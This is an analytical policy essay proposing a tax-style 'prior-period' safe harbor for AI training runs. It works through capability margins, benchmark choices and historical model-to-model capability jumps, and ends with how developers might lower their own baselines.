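| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | An earlier level of capability | The government would set the permitted growth | After most measures start, 18 months on | None, because it is a limit | The government could block a dangerous model |

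## The prior-period rule written out for AI training runs

Tax law requires the consultant to pay only the lesser of two amounts, one based on last year's tax and the other on this year's. An AI rule could have the same structure. Its central formula would be

assigned level = last measured level + fixed margin

The last measured level is the score of the developer's last measured model on an accepted test. The law would specify the margin. Before a training run, the developer would compare the assigned level with the capability threshold. If the assigned level was lower, it would have no pre-training duties. Otherwise, it would have to notify the regulator, assess the risks and secure its computers before the run began. After training, it would test the new model, and its duties would then depend on the actual score.

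The AI counterpart of the 90% rule would let a developer prepare for the level it expected the new model to reach, as long as the result was no more than a set tolerance above the forecast. Combining the two routes gives

required level = the lesser of (last measured level + margin) and (new model's level − tolerance)

A developer would owe no penalty if its precautions matched the required level. It could not calculate the required level until it had tested the new model, but it would know the assigned level from the start, and preparing for the assigned level would always be enough.

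The published text closest to the prior-period rule is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones. It also uses the last evaluated model as its baseline. The company repeats its full evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the baseline's effective compute. But before training a leading model further, the company must argue in writing that the next round won't take the model past a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. The prior-period rule would replace that argument with a calculation.

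### A worked example

Suppose a regulator scores models on a capability index from 0 to 200 and sets the threshold at 150. A developer's last model scored 130, and the margin is 10. The assigned level is 140, so the developer can start its next run without pre-training duties. It finishes training in June, and in July the model scores 155. From then on, the developer has to meet every duty that applies at 150 and above. It owes no penalty for training the model without the pre-training precautions, even though the score was 15 points above the assigned level.

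With a margin of 25, the assigned level would have been 155. The developer would have had to take the precautions before the run, so they would have been in place whenever the model passed 150.

A larger margin also calls for precautions on some runs that don't need them, and the developer's own forecast is useful in those cases. Suppose the tolerance is 3 points and the assigned level is 155, but the developer plans a modest run that it expects to reach 140. It takes no precautions. If the model scores 145, the required level is 142, which is below the threshold, so there is no penalty. If the model scores 155, the required level is 152, and the developer owes a penalty for the time it went without precautions.

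| Margin | Assigned level | What the developer does | New model's score | Required level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | Relies on the assigned level, takes no precautions | 155 | 140 | Duties begin on measurement; no penalty |
| 25 | 155 | Relies on the assigned level, takes precautions | 155 | 152 | Precautions already in place |
| 25 | 155 | Forecasts 140, takes no precautions | 145 | 142 | No duties; no penalty |
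| 25 | 155 | Forecasts 140, takes no precautions | 155 | 152 | Duties begin on measurement; penalty |

With a single threshold, the margin determines how high the last model must score before the next run carries duties. That score is 140 with a margin of 10 and 125 with a margin of 25. A developer whose last model scored 120 has no pre-training duties with either margin, and it stays protected even if its next model scores 190.

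The law would also need a deadline for the test after training, or a developer could delay the test and keep its protection. A month seems feasible. The EU code by Samwald and colleagues suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, set a goal of finishing testing and deciding on safeguards within about a month of the trigger for testing. METR's template has the company halt frontier development if, within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it can't confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities.

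### What to measure

Raw training compute suits this rule badly, although it is the easiest figure to check. A past figure helps when the coming one is uncertain, and developers know roughly how much compute they are about to use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method of estimating compute that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, partly because providers may have to estimate before training ends. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 operations, use 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within that tolerance, although the real total is just over the EU threshold. This already resembles the forecast route with a 30% tolerance, so a figure from the previous model would add little.

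Effective compute is harder to predict, so a past figure would help more. But Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. It depends on a measure of performance, and researchers have not agreed on which measure to use or when in a model's life to apply it. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute suitable for a company's internal decisions and suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks might eventually make it something like GDP per capita for AI.

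A general index like the one in the example would be simpler to explain but less informative about any one danger. Another candidate is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic used a version of this measure as an early warning in 2025. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, the company treated that as enough to rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research. Task length is easy to understand, but success at long programming tasks is weak evidence about biological weapons.

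The remaining option is a separate test for each danger, as in the EU code. METR's template sets benchmark limits for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and a limit on general ability. A model that reaches any one of these limits loses the lighter treatment. A safe harbor built this way would give each danger its own last score, margin and threshold. This option best fits the purpose of the duties, but it requires more testing and would still need a general index to cover dangers that nobody has learned to test for.

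### Adding or multiplying the margin

Whether the margin should be added to the last score or multiplied by it depends on the test's scale. METR's template lists a score of 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview on questions about laboratory procedures. Adding ten points would raise the vulnerability score by 71% but the laboratory score by only 14%. Multiplying by 1.5 would give 21% on vulnerabilities and about 110% on laboratory procedures, which is above the maximum score. For tests with a maximum score, the margin has to be in points, and the regulator has to replace the test before the best models approach that maximum.

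Compute and task length have no maximum and tend to grow by multiples, so a multiplied margin makes more sense. On a logarithmic scale the two forms are the same:

log(last measured level × *k*) = log(last measured level) + log *k*

Multiplied margins can still be much too small when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, nine times the growth that a developer using the ninefold figure had prepared for. The margin needed in practice depends on how much successive models have differed.

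A tax year lasts 12 months, but the time between AI models varies, and a margin that is generous for three months may be far too small for a year. The law could instead set a monthly allowance:

assigned level = last measured level + monthly allowance × months from the last measurement to the planned end of training

With an allowance of 2 points a month, a developer that scored 130 in January and planned to finish training in July would have an assigned level of 142. If it planned to finish in December, the level would be 152, and the developer would have to prepare. This version would also remove the incentive to stretch out a run. Its weakness is that the planned end date could slip, so the law would need to require a new calculation if the run took longer.

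### Which model supplies the score

Developers often train a small, cheap model soon after a large one. Suppose a company's main model scored 130 in March and its budget model scored 95 in May. If the latest score counted, the assigned level for the next large run would be 105, which is 95 plus the 10-point margin. The law should therefore use the highest score among the developer's recently measured models. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, since near-identical models would otherwise face redundant requirements. A family-wide score would also better reflect what the developer can build.

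The score should include unreleased models. Staff use some of these internally, sometimes to help build the next model, and a thief could steal them. Anthropic's 2026 policy extends its risk reports to internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behavior or automated research than the models already covered. These include at least any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If only released models counted, a developer could hold back a strong model and keep a low baseline for years, even without intending to manipulate it.

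The next choice is whether to test the model with or without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may record a refusal even when the model has the ability. Thieves could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing, so the version without safeguards is the relevant one for a duty to protect weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing models without safety mechanisms for this reason. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires companies to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Published scores don't always follow this practice. For example, the o1-preview score in METR's template comes from a version with safeguards. A law that accepted published scores would need to specify which version they describe.

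### How long a measurement lasts

A model can improve after its test, because developers find better prompts, connect it to new tools or train it a little more. Anthropic's former six-month trigger counted calendar time because the company had no good way to measure such improvements directly. A safe harbor could likewise let each score expire after six months. The developer would then have to retest the model with current tools before relying on its score. For example, a model that scored 130 in January might score 137 in August, raising the assigned level from 140 to 147.

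How long a score can reasonably remain valid depends on the pace of progress. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months. At the doubled pace, it quadruples in less than four months, so a score with a six-month limit would be out of date before it expired.

Expiry also matters when a developer keeps improving the same model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission counts all development after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life. If a safe harbor used that definition, a developer could improve one model for two years without starting a new run, and only a fixed expiry date would prompt a new assigned level.

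### Developers with no earlier model

If the law treated a company training its first model like a taxpayer with no return for the previous year, the company would have to rely on its own forecast. That is hard on newcomers, who have the least experience forecasting. Treating a newcomer's last score as zero would be worse, because its assigned level would be 10 and it could train a model of any size without precautions.

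The strongest model that anyone can download is a better baseline. Casper and colleagues call openly available resources a "zero-effort floor" for capability, since a company can match them without training anything. If the best open model scored 125, a newcomer's assigned level would be 135, whether or not it built on that model. This baseline would mostly suit small companies. A well-funded newcomer could try to train a frontier model right away, so the law would also need to cap the compute of a run that relied on someone else's score.

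A new company with no record of its own may also be a subsidiary of an experienced laboratory or a joint venture between experienced companies. Tax law counts a predecessor's income in determining whether a corporation is large, and Casper and colleagues define a developer to include separate legal entities in a formal partnership. A safe harbor could combine these ideas by giving each company the highest score of any predecessor, owner or partner in the project.

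### A run that uses a new method

Suppose the developer whose last model scored 130 plans a run with the same compute, but its researchers have found a new form of reinforcement learning that worked well in small experiments. The rule still assigns a level of 140. A limit on compute growth, such as the threefold limit suggested earlier, would not exclude the run. The margin is a poor guide to how much the new method will add, because the regulator would have based it on gains from older methods.

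Excluding runs that use a "new method" would not work well, since every run differs from the last in some way and the parties would have to argue about which differences matter. The code by Samwald and colleagues relies on that kind of judgment by requiring companies to reassess their safety frameworks if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a material change in how they develop models will undermine those frameworks. That is sensible for a general duty, but a safe harbor is supposed to settle such questions in advance.

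Lawmakers could base exclusions on narrower facts that a regulator can check. METR's template, for instance, withdraws its lighter treatment from models specially trained on chemical or biological data. An AI law might likewise deny the safe harbor to a run if the share of its compute used for reinforcement learning was more than twice the last model's share.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, would need its own provision. The European Commission's guidelines let providers leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would include it if the developer had trained the teacher itself. They criticize DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for its V3 model because it omitted the cost of the teacher. Under the Commission's method, a distilled model could count as a small increase in compute while inheriting much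 of its teacher's ability. A safe harbor based on measured scores could handle this better by using the teacher's score as the baseline if it was higher than the developer's own. If the teacher belonged to another company, the developer might have to test it first.

A list of excluded methods can't include methods that nobody has invented yet, and those may produce the largest surprises. The law would have to rely on tests during the run for those methods.

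### The largest developers

An AI law could treat large developers as tax law treats large corporations, which can rely on last year's figure only for the first instalment. A developer might count as large if it had trained any model with more than 10^26 operations in the past three years, which it would know before starting its next run. It could begin that run at the assigned level, but it would have to test the unfinished model during training and add precautions as the scores rose.

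Suppose a large developer starts with an assigned level of 140 and tests the model three times. The law adds 10 points to each interim score to allow for the training still to come.

| Share of planned compute used | Interim score | Score plus 10 | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 112 | 122 | None |
| 50% | 131 | 141 | None |
| 75% | 144 | 154 | Begin |
| 100% | 155 | | Continue |

The duties begin when a quarter of the compute is still unused, whereas under the ordinary rule they would begin only after the final test. The margin for interim scores might need to be larger than 10 if the developer saved most of its reinforcement learning for the end.

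Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar arrangement for a period when one of its models needed stronger security than the company had. Anthropic would monitor any new model during pretraining, and if that model became as capable as the existing one, it would pause training until the security was ready. The company also committed to warning internal stakeholders that such pauses might occur. A developer could avoid the pause by preparing early, so this version of the rule would encourage precautions even when the assigned level did not require them.

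A stricter law could exclude large developers completely, but the full safe harbor would then protect only companies behind the frontier, whose next models are the least likely to be the first to reach a dangerous threshold. California's exemption had much the same defect. The two-stage version is more useful because leading developers would still know what they need to do on the first day.

A safe harbor could also set a lower compute limit for a developer whose last score was near the threshold. For example, it could allow three times the last model's compute to a developer at 120 but only one and a half times to a developer at 138. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 policy let the officer in charge restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold step when a model was just below one of the policy's thresholds, until stronger safeguards were in place.

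### When the developer expects more than the assigned level

Suppose the developer with an assigned level of 140 has an internal forecast of 175. Under the tax rule's logic, the forecast is irrelevant, so the developer could skip precautions when training a model it expected to be 25 points over the threshold. Companies do make such forecasts. Under METR's template, staff send the chief executive periodic estimates of when the company's models may reach its thresholds, and in 2025 Anthropic planned to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next full assessment.

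An actual-knowledge exception would deny the safe harbor to a developer that believed, when it started, that the new model would reach the threshold. The developer would have to prepare for the greater of the assigned level and its own forecast, whereas tax law lets people pay the lesser amount. A developer that expected 145 and got 170 would still owe no penalty. The safe harbor would therefore cover unexpected growth but not growth the developer foresaw, which the consultant's safe harbor does cover.

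The strongest reason for the exception is that bystanders bear the risk, whereas in tax the Treasury does. The EU code and Anthropic's 2026 policy already take account of what a company knows or expects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "safe harbor" to mean reduced penalties for companies that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. It would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. A regulator would struggle to tell bad faith from reliance on an assigned level that the developer knew was far too low.

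The main difficulty with an exception based on actual knowledge is deciding what a company knows. One researcher's message predicting a breakthrough is not the belief of a company that may employ thousands of people. Even an official forecast is usually a range. Suppose the company's best estimate is 146, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a normal distribution. The chance of reaching the threshold of 150 is then about 34%, and it is unclear whether the company "knows" that the model will cross it. Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so much, yet the exception would make a company's duties depend on such forecasts.

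It would also discourage careful forecasting, as described earlier for any law that considers what developers knew. If the law required forecasts, developers would have reason to keep them low. A regulator could check whether about one in ten of the runs given a 10% chance of crossing the threshold did cross it, but collecting enough runs would take years because only a few companies train such models.

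A narrower exception could avoid some of these problems. Before each run, every developer would file a forecast, signed by a named executive, of the probability that the model would reach the threshold. If that probability was above 50%, the developer would have to test the model during the run and would lose the safe harbor for precautions against theft. It would keep the safe harbor for its other duties, so it would gain less by understating the probability. Filing a forecast that contradicted the company's documents for investors or its own budget planners would be a separate offense. Developers need those documents to raise money and reserve chips, so they could not easily stop writing them.

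This would still leave room for argument over whether a 45% probability should have been 55%. Such disputes are worth accepting for theft, which a developer cannot undo, but not for notices and written assessments, which it can complete late with much less harm. A larger margin would also make the exception less important, since fewer forecasts would exceed the assigned level.

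## How far capability rises from one model to the next

The tax rule works even when its margin is too small, because a shortfall costs the government only some interest. An AI safe harbor would depend much more on its margin, and developers have released enough models since 2024 to show how large that margin would have needed to be.

### Ability measured in task length

Task length, one of the possible measures for the rule, has a long published record. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. The tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, METR pays experienced specialists to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on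 each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for its successor, GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 1.5 times o3's, and Opus 4.6's was about 2.4 times Opus 4.5's. Both increases were far larger than 10%.

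In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days over its whole record, which begins in 2019.

The most recent values are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few long ones were left to distinguish it from a stronger model. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Since May 2026 it has warned that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models with no published horizon. In November, METR staff Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If the law had adopted this test, several leading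 developers would have had no usable "last measured level" when they planned their next runs.

Changing the test can also use up a small margin. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed.

### How long a margin lasts

If a horizon doubles every *D* months, then over *g* months it grows by a factor of

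2^(*g*/*D*)

A margin that allows for growth by a factor of *k* therefore lasts for

*g* = *D* × log₂ *k*

months. The table shows this for the doubling time of the full record, for the recent one rounded to four months, and for one half as long.

| Margin | Doubling every 6.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 days | 17 days | 8 days |
| Twofold | 6.5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
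| Fourfold | 13 months | 8 months | 4 months |

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. If capability doubles every four months, it rises 8% in two weeks, so a 10% margin could be nearly gone before the result arrived. At that rate, a developer that finished its next model six months after its last measurement would need a margin of about 180%.

However, equal multiples of time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin expressed as a multiple would be too small in the 2-to-30-minute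 range and more generous above it.

### Eighteen steps on a general index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers models released up to August 2026. The highest score rose by about 6 points per year until September 2024, when the first models trained to reason through problems step by step appeared, and has risen by about 14 points per year since.

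A percentage margin makes no sense on this index, because its zero point is arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A 10% margin on a score of 150 is 15 points, or more than a year of progress, whereas a 10% margin on a time horizon is about half a month of progress. A law would have to specify the margin in points.

The two measures can be roughly converted into each other. At 14 points a year and a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, one doubling corresponds to about 5 points. GPT-5's gain of 2.9 points over o3 then converts to a time horizon 1.5 times as long, which matches METR's figure. Opus 4.6's gain of 5.0 points converts to a doubling, while METR's figure is 2.4 times.

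The next table applies the conversion to OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models since early 2024. It leaves out previews, minor updates, smaller and coding versions, Pro versions, which use more computation per answer, and models that did not beat the developer's earlier ones, such as GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

| Step | Months between releases | Gain in points | Equivalent growth in time horizon |
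|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7.2 | 13.9 | 6.8 times |
| o1 to o3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 times |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 times |
| Claude 3 Opus to 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 times |
| 3.5 Sonnet to its October 2024 version | 4.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 times |
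| 3.5 Sonnet (October) to 3.7 Sonnet | 4.1 | 7.5 | 2.8 times |
| 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 times |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 times |
| Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 times |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 times |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 times |
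| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 times |

A 10% margin would have covered none of the 18 steps, since the smallest, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, was an increase of about 14%. A twofold margin would have covered 16, counting the step to Opus 4.6, which was right at the limit. A fourfold margin would have covered 17.

Both steps that exceeded a doubling were to a developer's first main model trained to reason, o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Anthropic. The margin would have failed when the training method changed, which is also when a developer is least able to forecast the result. More frequent measurement makes the steps smaller. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 that scored 135.8, and if that had counted as a measured model, the jump from GPT-4o would have split into two steps of about 7 points, each within a fourfold margin.

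### The model measured when training began

These steps make the margins look better than they would be in practice, because they compare each model with the one released before it, and a developer often begins a training run before it has tested that earlier model. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, so when Anthropic started training it, the last model it had measured must have been older than Opus 4.8.

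Using the model before the previous one as the baseline leaves 16 comparisons. A twofold margin would have covered only 4 of them.

| Margin | Previous model as baseline (18 steps) | The model before that as baseline (16 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (0.7 points) | 0 | 0 |
| Twofold (5 points) | 16 | 4 |
| Fourfold (10 points) | 17 | 14 |

Error in the scores also takes up part of the margin. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If the baseline were 3 points too low, that error alone would use up more than half of a twofold margin.

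Capability can also rise after pretraining. DeepSeek created R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a model it had already trained. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher. How a model is run affects its score too. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. If a developer tested the ordinary version and then trained its next model with the Pro version's methods in mind, its starting figure would be too low.

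### Sudden gains on particular tasks

A general index averages many tests, so it can rise steadily while results on one dangerous task change abruptly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute had hardened against attack, leaving no deliberate way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it unaided in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded.

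The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with a security team would be harder to attack. But the success rate rose from zero to 100% in less than five months. Multiplying the last model's score could not have allowed for that rise, since any multiple of zero is zero. Adding a margin of 25 percentage points would have allowed for a success rate of only 25%.

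A model's success rate on a long task can rise quickly even when its reliability on each step improves gradually. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model has to get every one right. At 70% reliability per step, it succeeds about 3% of the time. At 95% it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%.

ARC-AGI-3 shows a similar change on unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all of the environments and leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If scores had doubled every four months, the top score would still have been below 4% after those eight months.

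The same model scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Under a prior-period rule, the developer's baseline would have differed by almost 30 points depending on who configured the test.

These are selected cases, because a test whose scores jump attracts more attention than one whose scores rise a little with each release. ARC Prize also designed its test to expose a weakness, which developers could work on. These cases still show that a safe harbor with a separate level for each danger needs more than a margin on the last score. The abilities that most worry regulators often involve long chains of steps, like the ten-step attack, and a low score on such a test is weak evidence that the next model will also score low.

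### Faster progress at Anthropic

Any fixed margin also assumes that progress keeps roughly the same pace. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

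Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models reduced that estimate to 1.4. METR considered two explanations for this drop. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

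Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The published scores support a smaller change. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, then 1.7 times as fast, by about 22 points a year, until Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the second period to late July, when Opus 5 did not beat Fable 5, lowers the ratio to 1.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone fit a single jump with the same pace before and after, but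 that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the same chart as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.6 times as fast as before.

If the pace of improvement has doubled, a fourfold margin that used to last eight months now lasts four, and a regulator relying on older data would have set the margin much too low. If capability instead jumped once, the regulator could keep its assumed growth rate but would still need room for the next jump. In either case, a margin chosen in the summer of 2025 would have been too small for some of the models that followed.

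The pace could also increase. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though with considerable uncertainty. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires making researchers perhaps ten times as productive, and expects the productivity gain to grow as the models improve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

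In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Experts with access to the models could not settle the question, so the error allowance in the margin has to cover disputes about finished models as well as forecasts about new ones.

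### How predictable the trends are

Despite these surprises, the overall trends have been fairly smooth. METR found that steady doubling fits its time horizons better than a straight line or a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Epoch's scores since September 2024 lie close to a straight line. A regulator might therefore publish an expected rate of growth and base the margin on it.

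The rule depends on an individual measurement, however, and individual measurements are less steady than the trend. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected every model equally would hardly change the growth rate, but it would matter a great deal if the law compared one developer's horizon with a fixed threshold.

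How smooth the rise looks also depends on where the trend line starts. Extending Epoch's line for models not trained to reason predicts a top score of about 134 in mid-December 2024 (90% prediction interval 129 to 139), but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month. Epoch now treats reasoning models as a separate trend, which describes the past well but would have been little use to a regulator earlier in 2024. Scaling laws have the same limitation, as the break in OpenAI's loss trend in early 2026 showed.

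People who follow the data closely have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen good arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that in August. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the trend. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low.

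Another objection is that the benchmarks exaggerate gains in practical ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index at 80% reliability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon on its own work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in 2024 may be concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

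If Naam is right, a margin based on benchmarks is larger than necessary for most office work. The excess would be smaller for computer attacks, because a break-in is more like a benchmark task than like the daily work of a research team. It has a clear goal, and the attacker can tell at once whether it has worked.

### A margin that grows with time

The record supports a margin in two parts. One part grows with the time since the last measurement, as in the monthly allowance described earlier, and the other is a fixed cushion for measurement error and ordinary jumps. On Epoch's index, a rule using the recent trend and a twofold cushion would be

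assigned level = last measured level + 14 × years since that measurement + 5

This allowance would have covered 17 of the 18 steps between successive models and 15 of the 16 comparisons with the older baseline. Both misses come at the change from GPT-4o to reasoning models, and each is by less than a point. The twofold margin failed in 12 of the 16 comparisons with the older baseline, but the allowance does better there because it grows with the gap between models.

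However, nobody could have known the 14-point figure when the period began. A regulator writing the rule in early 2024 would have used the earlier trend of about 6 points a year. At that rate, the rule would have covered 16 of the 18 steps but only 11 of the 16 older baselines, and it would have missed o1 by more than 5 points. The regulator would have to revise the rate often, and a developer could be sure of its assigned level only once the regulator had set the rate for that run.

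The margin would also have led developers to overprepare. Over the 18 steps, it would have averaged about 8.4 points, while the actual gain averaged 3.8, so developers would have prepared for models with horizons almost twice as long as those of the models they produced. For a run that ended six months after the last measurement, the margin would be 12 points, equivalent to a horizon about five times as long. If progress has doubled in speed, it would be 19 points, or about fourteen times as long.

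With a margin that wide, a developer whose last model was within 12 points of the threshold, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate, would have to take full precautions before a six-month run. The safe harbor would then mostly spare developers well below the threshold. Those close to it would be more certain what to prepare for, but would still have to do most of the preparation.

A regulator could instead use the upper end of a published forecast. Epoch's trend predicts a leading score of about 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176, so the assigned level for any run ending that day would be 176. This would require no record from the developer and would help newcomers planning frontier runs. But it would assign the same level to a small company far behind the leaders, and it would no longer be a prior-period rule.

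None of these figures accounts for a jump like the one on the hardened network, where the previous model scored zero. For computer attacks and other dangers that involve many steps in sequence, the law could base the trigger for precautions on the general index instead of the last score on the specific test, or it could require tests during the training run. The general index is the better guide before training, when a low score on the specific test is weak evidence about the next model. The specific test becomes useful again during the run, because the unfinished model may succeed at parts of an attack before it can complete the whole.

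## How a developer could influence its own baseline

A prior-period rule needs a figure that people can't easily lower. Last year's tax mostly meets this requirement, although the consultant can shift it a little by sending a December invoice in January. At a 24% tax rate, delaying a $10,000 invoice cuts the next year's safe amount by $2,640 and saves about $123 in penalties at a 7% penalty rate. An AI developer's baseline is a test score, which it can lower without making the model weaker. A lower score might let it skip weeks of preparation before its next training run.

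Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. A factory that beats its target one year gets a higher target the next, so its managers have a reason to hold output back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes this way of setting targets as almost universal in economic planning, and models how a firm weighs a larger reward now against a harder target later.

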